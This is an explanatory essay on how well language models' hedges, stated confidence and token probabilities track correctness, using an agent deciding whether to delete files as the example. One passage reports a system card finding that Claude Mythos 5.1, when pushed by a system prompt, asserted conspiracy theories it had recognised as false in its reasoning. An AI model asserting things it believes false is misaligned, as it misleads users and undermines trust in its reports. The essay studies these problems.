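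The researchers also complain that models almost never had a word for very low confidence. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset included a word whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. This test seems harsh, because most of the datasets offer a fixed choice of answers. A blind guess on those is right 20% to 50% of the time, so such a word would have to mark answers that were less accurate than blind guesses.

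Larger and more accurate models generally had steadier words. Across the seven models in the accuracy study, the correlation between a model's overall accuracy and the variation of its words was −0.88. But steadier words can be less informative. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the steadiest words in Liu and Cohan's study, with a variation of 0.11 across datasets, but also the smallest differences between words, at 0.08. Phrases can easily keep their meanings across datasets if nearly all of them mean about the same level of confidence. Such phrases are close to the flat signal, which couldn't be used to choose between answers.

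### Hedging without doubt

Models learn to write from text in which people hedge for many reasons. Ulmer and colleagues counted hedging words in news, books, scientific papers and other sources, and found that their frequencies varied considerably by source. Hedging words that were common in these texts also tended to be common in models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. The researchers could not check whether the models had trained on those particular texts. Still, an agent that writes "it appears that" in a technical report may be following the style of technical reports.

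Politeness is another reason. People hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status. Similarly, the models in the role-playing test almost always expressed uncertainty when the prompt cast them as a citizen addressing a monarch. How well the hedges tracked errors also varied widely between models and roles, and in some cases the hedges went with right answers rather than wrong ones.

Some hedges seem to be automatic, though a person would take them as warnings just like genuine ones. Liu and Cohan found that the biggest mismatches with human readings involved words models used when their answers were highly consistent. They suggest that models use these words regardless of doubt, while the words that go with inconsistent answers are more genuine hedges.

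The evidence that Ulmer and colleagues review suggests that human ratings mostly discourage models from expressing caution. Reward models penalised hedges, and they preferred plain statements even to ones with phrases like "I'm certain". This encourages models to leave out both kinds of phrase, which makes the lack of a hedge a less reliable sign of confidence.

The examples used to train models to follow instructions may add to this. In three of the four collections of these examples that Ulmer and colleagues examined, words that strengthen a claim outnumbered words that weaken it, though many words were ambiguous. The exception was the collection for Tülu 3, a family of open models. Yet Liu, Yona and colleagues found that Tülu 3 models often expressed uncertainty less readily than the Llama 3.1 models they build on, so the balance of words can't be the whole explanation.

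Tests can also reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If developers train models on such scores, or use them to choose between versions, they favour guessing. The test also gives "Lima" and "probably Lima" the same score, so it provides no incentive to hedge the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

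### Abstention and confident error in newer models

Some current tests do penalise wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on 41 topics without web search, gives one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. This scoring sets an action threshold of 0.5, far below the 0.95 that the owner needs for deleting files.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 (the same model with stricter safeguards), published on September 1, 2026, gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 on this test. The net score is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered incorrectly, so Mythos 5.1 answered at most 21.5% of the questions wrongly, and at least 78.5% of the answers it gave were right. This is a large improvement on the older models that answered most SimpleQA questions wrongly, although the two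 tests have different questions.

Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. This added about as many wrong answers as right ones, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. The change makes little difference on a trivia test, but it would be very harmful in an agent that deletes files.

A good net score can also hide a tendency to guess. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which balances correct recall against invented facts, but only 15th on a measure of how often a model admits ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer. A model can rank higher on the first measure than on the second if it answers enough questions correctly. For example, a model that got 70 questions right and 20 wrong and abstained on 10 would have a net score of 50, while one that got 40 right and 10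 wrong and abstained on 50 would have a net score of 30. But when the first model didn't give the right answer, it would give a wrong one two-thirds of the time, compared with one-sixth for the second. The second model's behavior is safer when an agent is working outside its knowledge.

These tests have no separate grade for hedged answers, so they measure how often a model is wrong but not whether it hedged when it was wrong. A model can also sound confident because of its instructions, even when it doesn't believe what it says. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. When a system prompt pushed it to, the model sometimes asserted conspiracy theories that it had recognised as false in its reasoning, because it judged that the request would do little harm.

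Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1's successor, Mythos 5.2, on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes an exercise in which expert teams used the model for research tasks. The model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overestimated how new minor variations on existing work were. Judging whether anyone at a company still needs a folder is more like judging novelty than like answering a trivia question with an answer key.

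## Are token probabilities a better guide than what the model says?

When an agent writes "the files are probably unused", it also computes a probability for every token in the sentence. A program that can read those probabilities doesn't need to work out what "probably" means. Whether they are a better guide to the truth depends on the kind of answer, the model's training and which probability the program reads.

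### From option letters to a probability

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest case. Suppose a prompt asks what to do with a folder, offers A (delete), B (archive), C (keep) and D (ask the owner), and ends with "Answer:". The network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A program takes the scores for the four letters and converts them into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

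Here *z*ᵢ is the score for option *i*, and *T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. If the scores are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the probabilities are about 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. The model answers A with a token confidence of 81%.

Temperature scaling adjusts *T* to improve calibration. Suppose the model has been right only 55% of the time when its token confidence was 81%. Setting *T* to 2 halves the scores and lowers the probability of A to 55%. In practice, developers choose the single value of *T* that best fits a set of questions with known answers. The top option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. But one constant can't correct a model that is overconfident about invoices and underconfident about log files, because it moves confidence in the same direction for both.

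### Why free text is harder

An agent that names a folder's owner in its own words might write "finance", "the finance team" or "it belongs to finance". If each version has a probability of 30%, the total probability for finance is 90%, but whichever version the agent writes has a probability of only 30%. Duan and colleagues note that early measures of token uncertainty often wrongly count this variety of wording as doubt about the answer.

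Length causes another problem. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so 20 tokens at 95% each give 36%, and 100 such tokens give 0.6%. Researchers usually correct for length, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). A common method is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 95% in both cases. However, the mean can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If 19 tokens have a probability of 99% and the token that names the owner has 20%, the geometric mean is still 91%.

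Many models also reason in writing before they answer. Once a model has written "so the folder is safe to delete", the letter A is almost certain to follow, however weak the argument was. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) explains that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread across its whole chain of reasoning, and the final token captures only a small part of it.

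Finally, token probabilities may not be available. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports no score based on token probabilities for 11 of the roughly 80 models tested, including all those from Anthropic and DeepSeek.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by comparing what several answers mean. In the method that *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes, a program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ. A second, smaller model checks whether each answer follows from each of the others. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. "Finance owns it" and "it belongs to the finance team" would share a group, but "finance or legal owns it" would not join them, because it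 doesn't imply that finance is the owner.

The program then calculates the entropy of the groups, where *q*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*:

*H* = −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) notes that with five samples, the entropy *H* ranges from 0 bits when all the answers agree to 2.32 bits when they all differ. If four answers name finance and one names legal, *H* is 0.72 bits.

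A program can't compare entropy with an action threshold until somebody has recorded how often answers at each level of entropy are right, because entropy is not a probability. Even an entropy of zero is weak evidence when there are only five samples. A model that names finance as the owner only 55% of the time will still name it in all five samples about 5% of the time. Entropy is also zero when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, although *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that token confidence could in principle catch such an error, if the model assigns that answer a low probability.

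### What training on human feedback changed

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in text. If the right continuation is A in 70% of similar cases, the model minimises its error by giving A a probability of 70%. This encourages calibration, and early studies found that pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chat model by training it further on example conversations and rewarding the answers that people prefer. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance, and people reward only the right answer. A model that always chooses A earns the reward 70% of the time, while one that chooses A 70% of the time and B otherwise earns it 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of choosing A towards 100%, although the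 evidence supports only 70%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 among the works that found worse calibration after this further training.

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than the model's probability for the answer, which they estimated by sampling. This suggested that developers could simply ask a chat model to state its confidence as a number.

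Later work confirms that training after pretraining can make token probabilities less calibrated, but it doesn't always confirm that the remedy works. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of six open models on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of token confidence rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. Most of the increase in ECE came from the later training, and the chat format added less than 0.03. The comparison treats all the later training as one step, so it can't show how much of the increase came from human feedback.

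In the same chat models, the average ECE was 0.61 for stated percentages, 0.50 for ratings from "very low" to "very high", and 0.29 for the probability of "true" when the models were asked whether an answer was correct. This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, but the test put stated confidence at an unusual disadvantage. The models had to rate all four options for each question, including the three wrong ones, and the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer. When the prompt presented the same options as a user's answers, the stated percentages were 18 points lower on average.

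### Eighty models, one set of questions

Tao and colleagues compared token confidence, stated percentages and hedging words in the same replies to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question. They used a single prompt to request a short explanation, an answer, a percentage and, if the model was unsure, a hedge. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored how confident the wording sounded. Token confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole reply, so it covered the explanation as well as the chosen letter.

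Averaged over all the models, hedging did best, with roughly a 10% improvement in both ECE and AUROC over the next-best signal. Individual models varied a great deal:

| Model | ECE: token | ECE: stated | ECE: hedging | AUROC: token | AUROC: stated | AUROC: hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Grok 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
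| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

For GPT-4.1, token confidence had the best calibration (ECE) of the three measures but the worst discrimination (AUROC), so a developer who looked at only one of these metrics would choose differently depending on which it was.

Hedging's lead is less reliable than it looks. Qwen3 0.6B, a small model that got three-quarters of the questions wrong, has a slightly higher AUROC for hedging than GPT-4.1. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often failed to follow the instructions and the judging model gave those replies low confidence. Many of those replies were also wrong, so their AUROC partly measured whether the models had followed instructions.

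The judging model may have added its own bias. It saw the question along with the reply, and Belem and colleagues found that models interpret the same hedge as less confident when the claim is false. A judge that knew the answer could therefore give lower scores to wrong replies than to right ones with identical hedges. The judge was tested only on statements that nobody could verify, such as whether somebody's boss owns a blue car, so the test couldn't reveal this bias.

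The study also compares six Qwen3 models before and after further training, showing the effects on calibration and discrimination separately. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Pretrained | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, token | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| ECE, stated | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| AUROC, token | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, stated | 0.60 | 0.66 |

In all six models, further training made token probabilities less well calibrated and stated confidence better calibrated. Stated confidence ended up very slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, which fits the result of Tian and colleagues. But token probabilities also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones in five of the six models.

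### Do the two signals agree?

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) measured how closely stated confidence follows token confidence in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, including both pretrained and chat versions. The models answered questions with fixed options and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

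Across individual questions, the average correlation between the rating and the token probability was only 0.135. It was 0.48 when the researchers first averaged both signals over whole tasks, but that figure is little use to an agent, which has to act on one claim at a time. Chat models often gave high ratings and had token probabilities close to 1, so there was little variation for the two signals to share. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers another possible reason for the weak correlation. It found that models represent their accuracy and stated confidence in almost perpendicular directions, so one can change with little effect on the other.

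In the pretrained models, the ECE was about 0.13 for token confidence and 0.19 for the ratings. In the chat models, it was about 0.29 for both. As in the Qwen3 comparison, token confidence was no longer better calibrated than the ratings, but this time the ratings got worse too. The prompts may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues showed the pretrained models examples with ratings of 4 to 6, which probably lowered the models' own ratings. The prompt in the 80-model study contained no example ratings.

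For free-text answers, the researchers compared the ratings with semantic entropy computed from five samples. The correlation between the rating and low entropy in Llama and Mistral chat models ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia questions, but only from −0.02 to 0.25 on questions about a passage in the middle of a conversation. An agent's work is usually more like the second task, where a rating is a poor substitute for sampling.

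Irrelevant text also affected the ratings. Three models gave slightly higher ratings after praise, after criticism and after nonsense about talking to a toaster. The correlation between the ratings and token confidence fell from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. An agent's prompt may contain a lot of text like this, including complaints from users and messages from other agents.

### Why the studies disagree

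A weak correlation doesn't show which signal is closer to the truth, so the signals have to be compared with the right answers. In June 2026, Kumaran did this for four chat models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Token confidence had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80. Confidence labels scored between 0.53 and 0.65, and percentages between 0.51 and 0.68. In reasoning models, however, stated confidence beat token confidence in four of seven comparisons. (Stated confidence also predicts whether a model will stand by its answer, which is a separate matter from whether the answer is right.)

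So token confidence has a clear advantage when a model picks a letter immediately, but loses it when the model reasons first. The Qwen3 32B result in the 80-model study seems to contradict this, since token confidence discriminated best there even though the model had reasoned. The choice of tokens may explain the difference. Kumaran used the probabilities of the options, while Tao and colleagues averaged over a reply that included an explanation, and some of the uncertainty would appear in that explanation.

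The same answer can have a very different token probability depending on the prompt before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took short answers that five chat models had already given, along with their stated confidence, and measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. A likely reason is that chat models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer such as "Lima" improbable even if the model's confidence in it is high.

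The change in prompt also altered which answers looked most reliable, and therefore which signal won:

| Comparison | AUROC: token | AUROC: stated |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran, option letter without reasoning | 0.62–0.80 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Kim and Kang, after a bare question | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Kim and Kang, after the original prompt | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Tao and colleagues, GPT-4.1's whole reply | 0.68 | 0.75 |

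When Kim and Kang used multiple-choice answers instead, changing the prompt shifted the AUROC gap between the two signals by only 0.04 on average, and never changed which signal was better. Token confidence is much less sensitive to the prompt when the answer is a single letter.

Stated confidence is no more consistent than token probabilities. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it had to give a number. Researchers who asked only for numbers could easily conclude that this model cannot tell when it is uncertain.

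The task also affects the scores. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) found that token confidence for questions about images typically had an ECE below 0.05 on ScienceQA, a relatively easy set. On AI2D, one of the harder sets, GPT-4o's ECE reached 0.55. In the 80-model study, hedging separated correct from incorrect answers over 10% better on subjects such as mathematics and physics than on subjects such as law and history.

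Lucky guesses limit every signal on multiple-choice tests, because no signal can distinguish a guess that happened to be right from one that happened to be wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) works out the limit for Gemma 3 12B on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options. The model got 38.6% right, and about 53% of those right answers were probably guesses. Even a perfect signal would separate only the other 47% from the wrong answers and would do no better than chance on the guesses:

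0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.735

Agreement between the model's samples had an AUROC of 0.605 on this test, which is much closer to a maximum of 0.735 than to a maximum of 1. Comparing AUROCs from tests of different difficulty is therefore a poor way to tell which signal is better.

### Choosing a signal

If an agent chooses from a fixed list without reasoning first, and its developer can read the token probabilities, token confidence is the best-supported option. The developer should measure and calibrate it with the exact prompt the agent uses, because Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted for one prompt does not carry over to another. For example, changing the instructions from "choose an action" to "choose an action and explain it" could make the old correction useless.

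If the agent reasons before it chooses, the probability of the final token is a poor guide, and stated confidence is usually the alternative that takes the least computation. It may be the only alternative if the provider hides the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues advise checking first that the confidence ratings vary. If nearly all of them are 9 or 10, they can't be used to make fine distinctions between actions.

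Sampling suits free-text answers and can also help with multiple choice. Tao and colleagues drew ten extra answers per question from several Qwen3 models and measured how many contradicted the original. For the 32B model without reasoning, this gave an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.15 and 0.71 for the best results from a single reply. For the 8B model, sampling improved only calibration, since its AUROC of 0.73 was the same as for hedging. Sampling requires ten more replies for each decision, which is reasonable before an irreversible deletion but not before every file read.

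Hedging words take almost no extra compute, and the 80-model study suggests that, when a prompt asks for them, they sort answers reasonably well by how likely they are to be correct. But their reliability varies by task, so they are a poor choice when a decision requires a probability.

Stated confidence is still not a good way for one agent to check another's claim. When Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate, the right answer received only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong one. The right answer received less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%.

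### What combining signals adds

Two signals are better than one if each catches errors the other misses. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested a combination on three open reasoning models. They averaged the share of samples that gave the most common answer with the mean stated confidence of those samples. The table shows the resulting AUROC.

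| Subject | Stated, one sample | Stated, eight samples | Agreement, eight samples | Combined, two samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Other sciences | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Using both signals with two samples works better than using either one alone with eight. Weighting votes by stated confidence can also improve accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano, a simple majority vote was right 73% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three confidence phrases raised this to 75%, and weighting it by a rating from 0 to 10 raised it to 78%.

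Adding stated confidence to another measure can also help very little. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), adding it to a score calculated from the model's reasoning raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.112, depending on the model and task. The gain was smallest in a case where stated confidence did well by itself, with an AUROC of 0.75, but mostly duplicated the information in the other score. Similarly, Kumaran found that in models that answered without reasoning, verbal measures added very little information about correctness beyond token confidence.

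A combined score also needs calibrating before an agent can act on it. Suppose two samples both say that a folder is safe to delete, each with a stated confidence of 90%. Agreement is 1, so the combined score is (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95. This just meets the threshold for a deletion that gains $10 if the folder is safe to delete and loses $190 if it isn't. But the score averages two different kinds of number, and Del and colleagues tested only how well such scores sort answers. If answers with this score are right 85% of the time, each deletion loses $20 on average.

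## Can a model's hedges be corrected?

A developer whose agent hedges badly can change the numbers that software attaches to its words, or can prompt or train the agent to choose different words. Changing the numbers takes less work because it needs only a record of the agent's claims and whether each was right.

### Fitting a word table to the record

Duan and colleagues started from their table of the values people give hedging words, such as 0.92 for "almost certain", 0.66 for "likely" and 0.46 for "possible". They prompted models to include hedging words in their answers and list the ones they had used. A program then looked up each word and averaged the values. In "I believe it is likely", "I believe" has a value of 0.67 and "likely" 0.66, so the phrase averages about 0.66. Multiplying the values, the reading that worried Sherman Kent, would give 0.44.

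With these human values, the hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight model-dataset pairs. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where the AUROC was 0.41. This is below the chance level of 0.5, so GPT-4o's wording tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

Duan and colleagues' method, VOCAL, replaces the human values with values learned from a model's own answers. It looks for the values that minimise the average of this quantity, called cross-entropy:

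−*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*)

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the average value of the hedging words in the answer. Suppose "probably" is the only hedge in 40 answers, and 30 of them are right. The total is smallest when "probably" has a value of 30/40, or 0.75. So the fitted value of a word used alone is the share of past answers with that word that were right. When an answer contains several hedges, the method has to divide the effect of a right or wrong result among them.

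The researchers fitted the values on 300 questions from each dataset and tested them on other questions. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.41 to about 0.6, which is little better than the 0.59 that reversing the ranking in the human table would have given. In six comparisons on other datasets, VOCAL's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, and it beat two measures based on token probabilities in five of them. So a fitted table extracts some information from hedges with almost no effort, but not very much.

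Calibration is easier to fix. After a further correction, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.03 on three datasets and was only 0.005 on GSM8K. But a signal with an AUROC of about 0.6 is not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones than a signal that gives every answer the same confidence.

### What the learned values look like

Some of the values that VOCAL learned for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, are hard to believe:

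| Phrase | Human table | Fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Pretty sure | not listed | 1.00 |
| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Duan and colleagues read these gaps as evidence that language models use hedging words differently from people. That is probably true of some common words. But the fit also produces values of exactly 0 or 1 when a word appears only once or twice. For example, if answers with "pretty sure" are right 80% of the time but the data contains only three of them, there is about a 50% chance that all three are right and the phrase gets a value of 1.00.

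The published lists give no counts, but apart from 0 and 1, every value in GPT-4o's list is a multiple of 1/31 to three decimal places, as it would be if each value were an average of 31 yes-or-no results. Eight phrases, including "very likely", "because" and "can", share the value 0.355, though they are unlikely to have the same accuracy. AUROC also rose from about 0.52 to 0.60 when the researchers increased the training data from 100 to 500 samples, so too little data was at least part of the problem.

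The values for GPT-3.5 are even stranger. "Not completely confident" has a value of 0.76 on SciQ and 0.003 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On MedQA, "could be" has a value of 0.995 and "highly likely" has a value of 0.008. The list also includes "most appropriate" and "best course of action", which look like wording from exam questions rather than signs of doubt.

An agent that trusted such a table would be dangerous, because a value of 1.00 exceeds every action threshold. After three uses of "pretty sure" that happened to be right, the agent could risk any loss, however large.

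VOCAL tries to steady the values of rare words by pulling similar words together. It adds a penalty for each pair of words *i* and *j*:

*γ* *W*ᵢⱼ (*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ)²

*W*ᵢⱼ measures how similar the two words are, and *γ* sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is sound, but *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of three-character sequences that two expressions have in common, which has little to do with meaning. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of the six sequences found in either, so they score 0.67. "Likely" and "very likely" score 0.44, and "likely" and "probable" score 0. The penalty therefore pulls opposites together but has no effect on synonyms. The effect is small because *γ* is only 0.005, but it is largest for rare words, which are the ones that need help.

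A safer correction would start each hedge at the model's overall accuracy and adjust it as evidence comes in. If the model is right 70% of the time, the developer could treat each hedge as if it had already appeared in ten answers, seven of them right. If three answers with "pretty sure" then all turned out right, the phrase's value would rise to 10/13, or about 0.77, instead of 1.00.

### Swapping one phrase for another

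Software can use a table to reinterpret a hedge, but a person reading the same report still sees the original word. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) correct the word itself. They represent each phrase as a probability distribution, so "maybe" might be a wide distribution centred on 50%. They then look for the set of phrase replacements that would most reduce a writer's calibration error without greatly changing how often the writer uses each phrase. The result is a list of instructions, such as "change 30% of your uses of 'likely' to 'maybe'".

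They first tried this on radiologists, using 2,662 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital and treating the matching CT scans as the truth. For edema (a build-up of fluid), the method recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". A radiologist can follow that advice more easily than an instruction to multiply their confidence by 0.8.

For language models, the researchers used a fixed list of 12 phrases that GPT-4o proposed. The table shows their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column is the Brier score from ignoring the hedges and always using the model's overall accuracy as the probability.

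| Model | ECE: stated percentage | ECE: phrase | ECE: after swaps | Brier: after swaps | Brier: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The swaps corrected most of the overconfidence, but the corrected phrases were barely more useful than no phrases at all. The models were right only about a third of the time, and the correction mainly lowered their confidence to that level. Reinterpreting or replacing words can't make hedges useful if they don't separate right answers from wrong ones, just as it couldn't make the flat signal useful.

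### Rewriting hedges from a better signal

One way around this limit is to get the confidence from somewhere else and use the hedge only to express it. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a system that can do this. In its most successful version, the model answers a question 20 times and a program groups the answers by meaning. If 18 of the 20 agree, the initial confidence *μ* is 90%. The program then corrects *μ* with a formula fitted to past answers, called Platt scaling:

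log(*μ*′ / (1 − *μ*′)) = *w* log(*μ* / (1 − *μ*)) + *b*

With *w* = 1 and *b* = −1.35, the formula changes odds of 9 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, so 90% becomes 70%. The program then searches a list of hedging expressions for the five that readers would interpret as closest to 70%, and a language model rewrites the answer using them. Without the list, the rewritten wording followed the corrected number much less closely, which suggests that models need help choosing a hedge even when they are given the right number.

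The evidence that readers would understand these hedges correctly is weaker. To build the list, the researchers used three small language models to estimate how confident each expression sounded, and they used the same models to grade the rewritten answers. They compared the models' ratings with human ratings, but people might still read the final answers differently.

When the reader is a program, the rewriting is also unnecessary, since the system already has a corrected probability.

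### When the work changes

All of these corrections use past answers, so they depend on future work being similar. Suppose an agent's "probably" is right 90% of the time on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, and the agent uses the word equally often on both. If half the tasks are easy, "probably" means 70%:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

If the agent moves to a server where four tasks in five are hard, it means 58%:

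0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

The agent and its accuracy on each kind of task haven't changed. Suppose that deleting a folder correctly gains $10 and a mistake costs $20, so the threshold for deleting is 67%. A program using the old table would keep acting on "probably", and its average result per deletion would fall from a $1 gain to a $2.60 loss.

Even the original 70% was not right for any particular task. A program that could tell easy tasks from hard ones would act only on the easy ones, gaining $7 each time and avoiding an average loss of $5 on each hard one. A separate table for each kind of work could help, but it would split an already small sample. Liu, Zong and colleagues found that the models' ranking of their own hedging words also changed between datasets, so separate tables can't fully solve the problem.

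Yeh and colleagues tested how well their correction works on a different task by fitting it on one dataset and applying it to the other two. The table shows the average reduction in a version of ECE for five open models, with agreement between samples as the signal. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension.

| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
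| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every correction helped on every dataset, and sometimes a correction learned from one dataset worked better on another than that dataset's own correction. Yeh and colleagues explain that a dataset on which models are badly overconfident produces a stronger correction, which also helps on other datasets if the models err in the same direction there. An agent that is overconfident about invoices but underconfident about log files doesn't meet that condition.

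### Prompting for honest words

The other approach is to change what the model writes, and the easiest way is to ask. Liu, Yona and colleagues found that a simple request to express uncertainty achieved little, so they developed MetaFaith, a method for writing better requests. One language model follows a "master prompt" to write instructions for another, using ideas from research on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Following those instructions, the second model reflects on how sure it is and includes that in its answer. The instructions go into the system prompt, so the method works with any model that follows instructions.

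The researchers reported that these prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, where faithfulness is the match between how decisive a model sounds and how consistent its answers are. People preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request 83% of the time.

A later test by some of the same researchers found smaller gains. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) used a revised faithfulness score on which 1 is perfect. MetaFaith's prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.67 and Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.63, but accuracy fell by three or four percentage points. Even with these prompts, GPT-5 scored only 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70.

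Training worked much better. The researchers had the two small models attach a numerical confidence to every sentence, and rewarded them when that number matched how often their other answers supported the sentence. Among the better responses, they gave extra weight to those in which the model also correctly predicted how close this match would be. Faithfulness rose to 0.84 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen, with no loss of accuracy. Faithfulness barely changed when a separate language model then turned the numbers into hedges. The training questions came from a single trivia dataset, but the improvement held on ten datasets, including mathematics.

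Faithfulness is an odd target for an agent, though, because a model can be consistently wrong. After training, Llama was right 41% of the time, and its agreement with itself had a Brier score of 0.26 as a forecast of whether it was right. Giving 41% as the probability every time would have scored about 0.24. So Llama had learned to report its internal confidence quite accurately, but that confidence was a poor guide to the truth. (Qwen's was better, with a Brier score of 0.19.)

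### Rewarding honest confidence

The alternative is to reward a model for confidence that matches the facts. Ordinary reasoning training, like many tests, scores only whether an answer is right, which encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* as well, and subtract a Brier penalty from its reward:

reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

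As before, *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is:

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model controls *q*, and the second term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. With *p* = 0.8, stating 80% gives an average reward of 0.64, while stating 100% gives 0.60. When the model is honest, its expected reward is *p*², which grows with *p*, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

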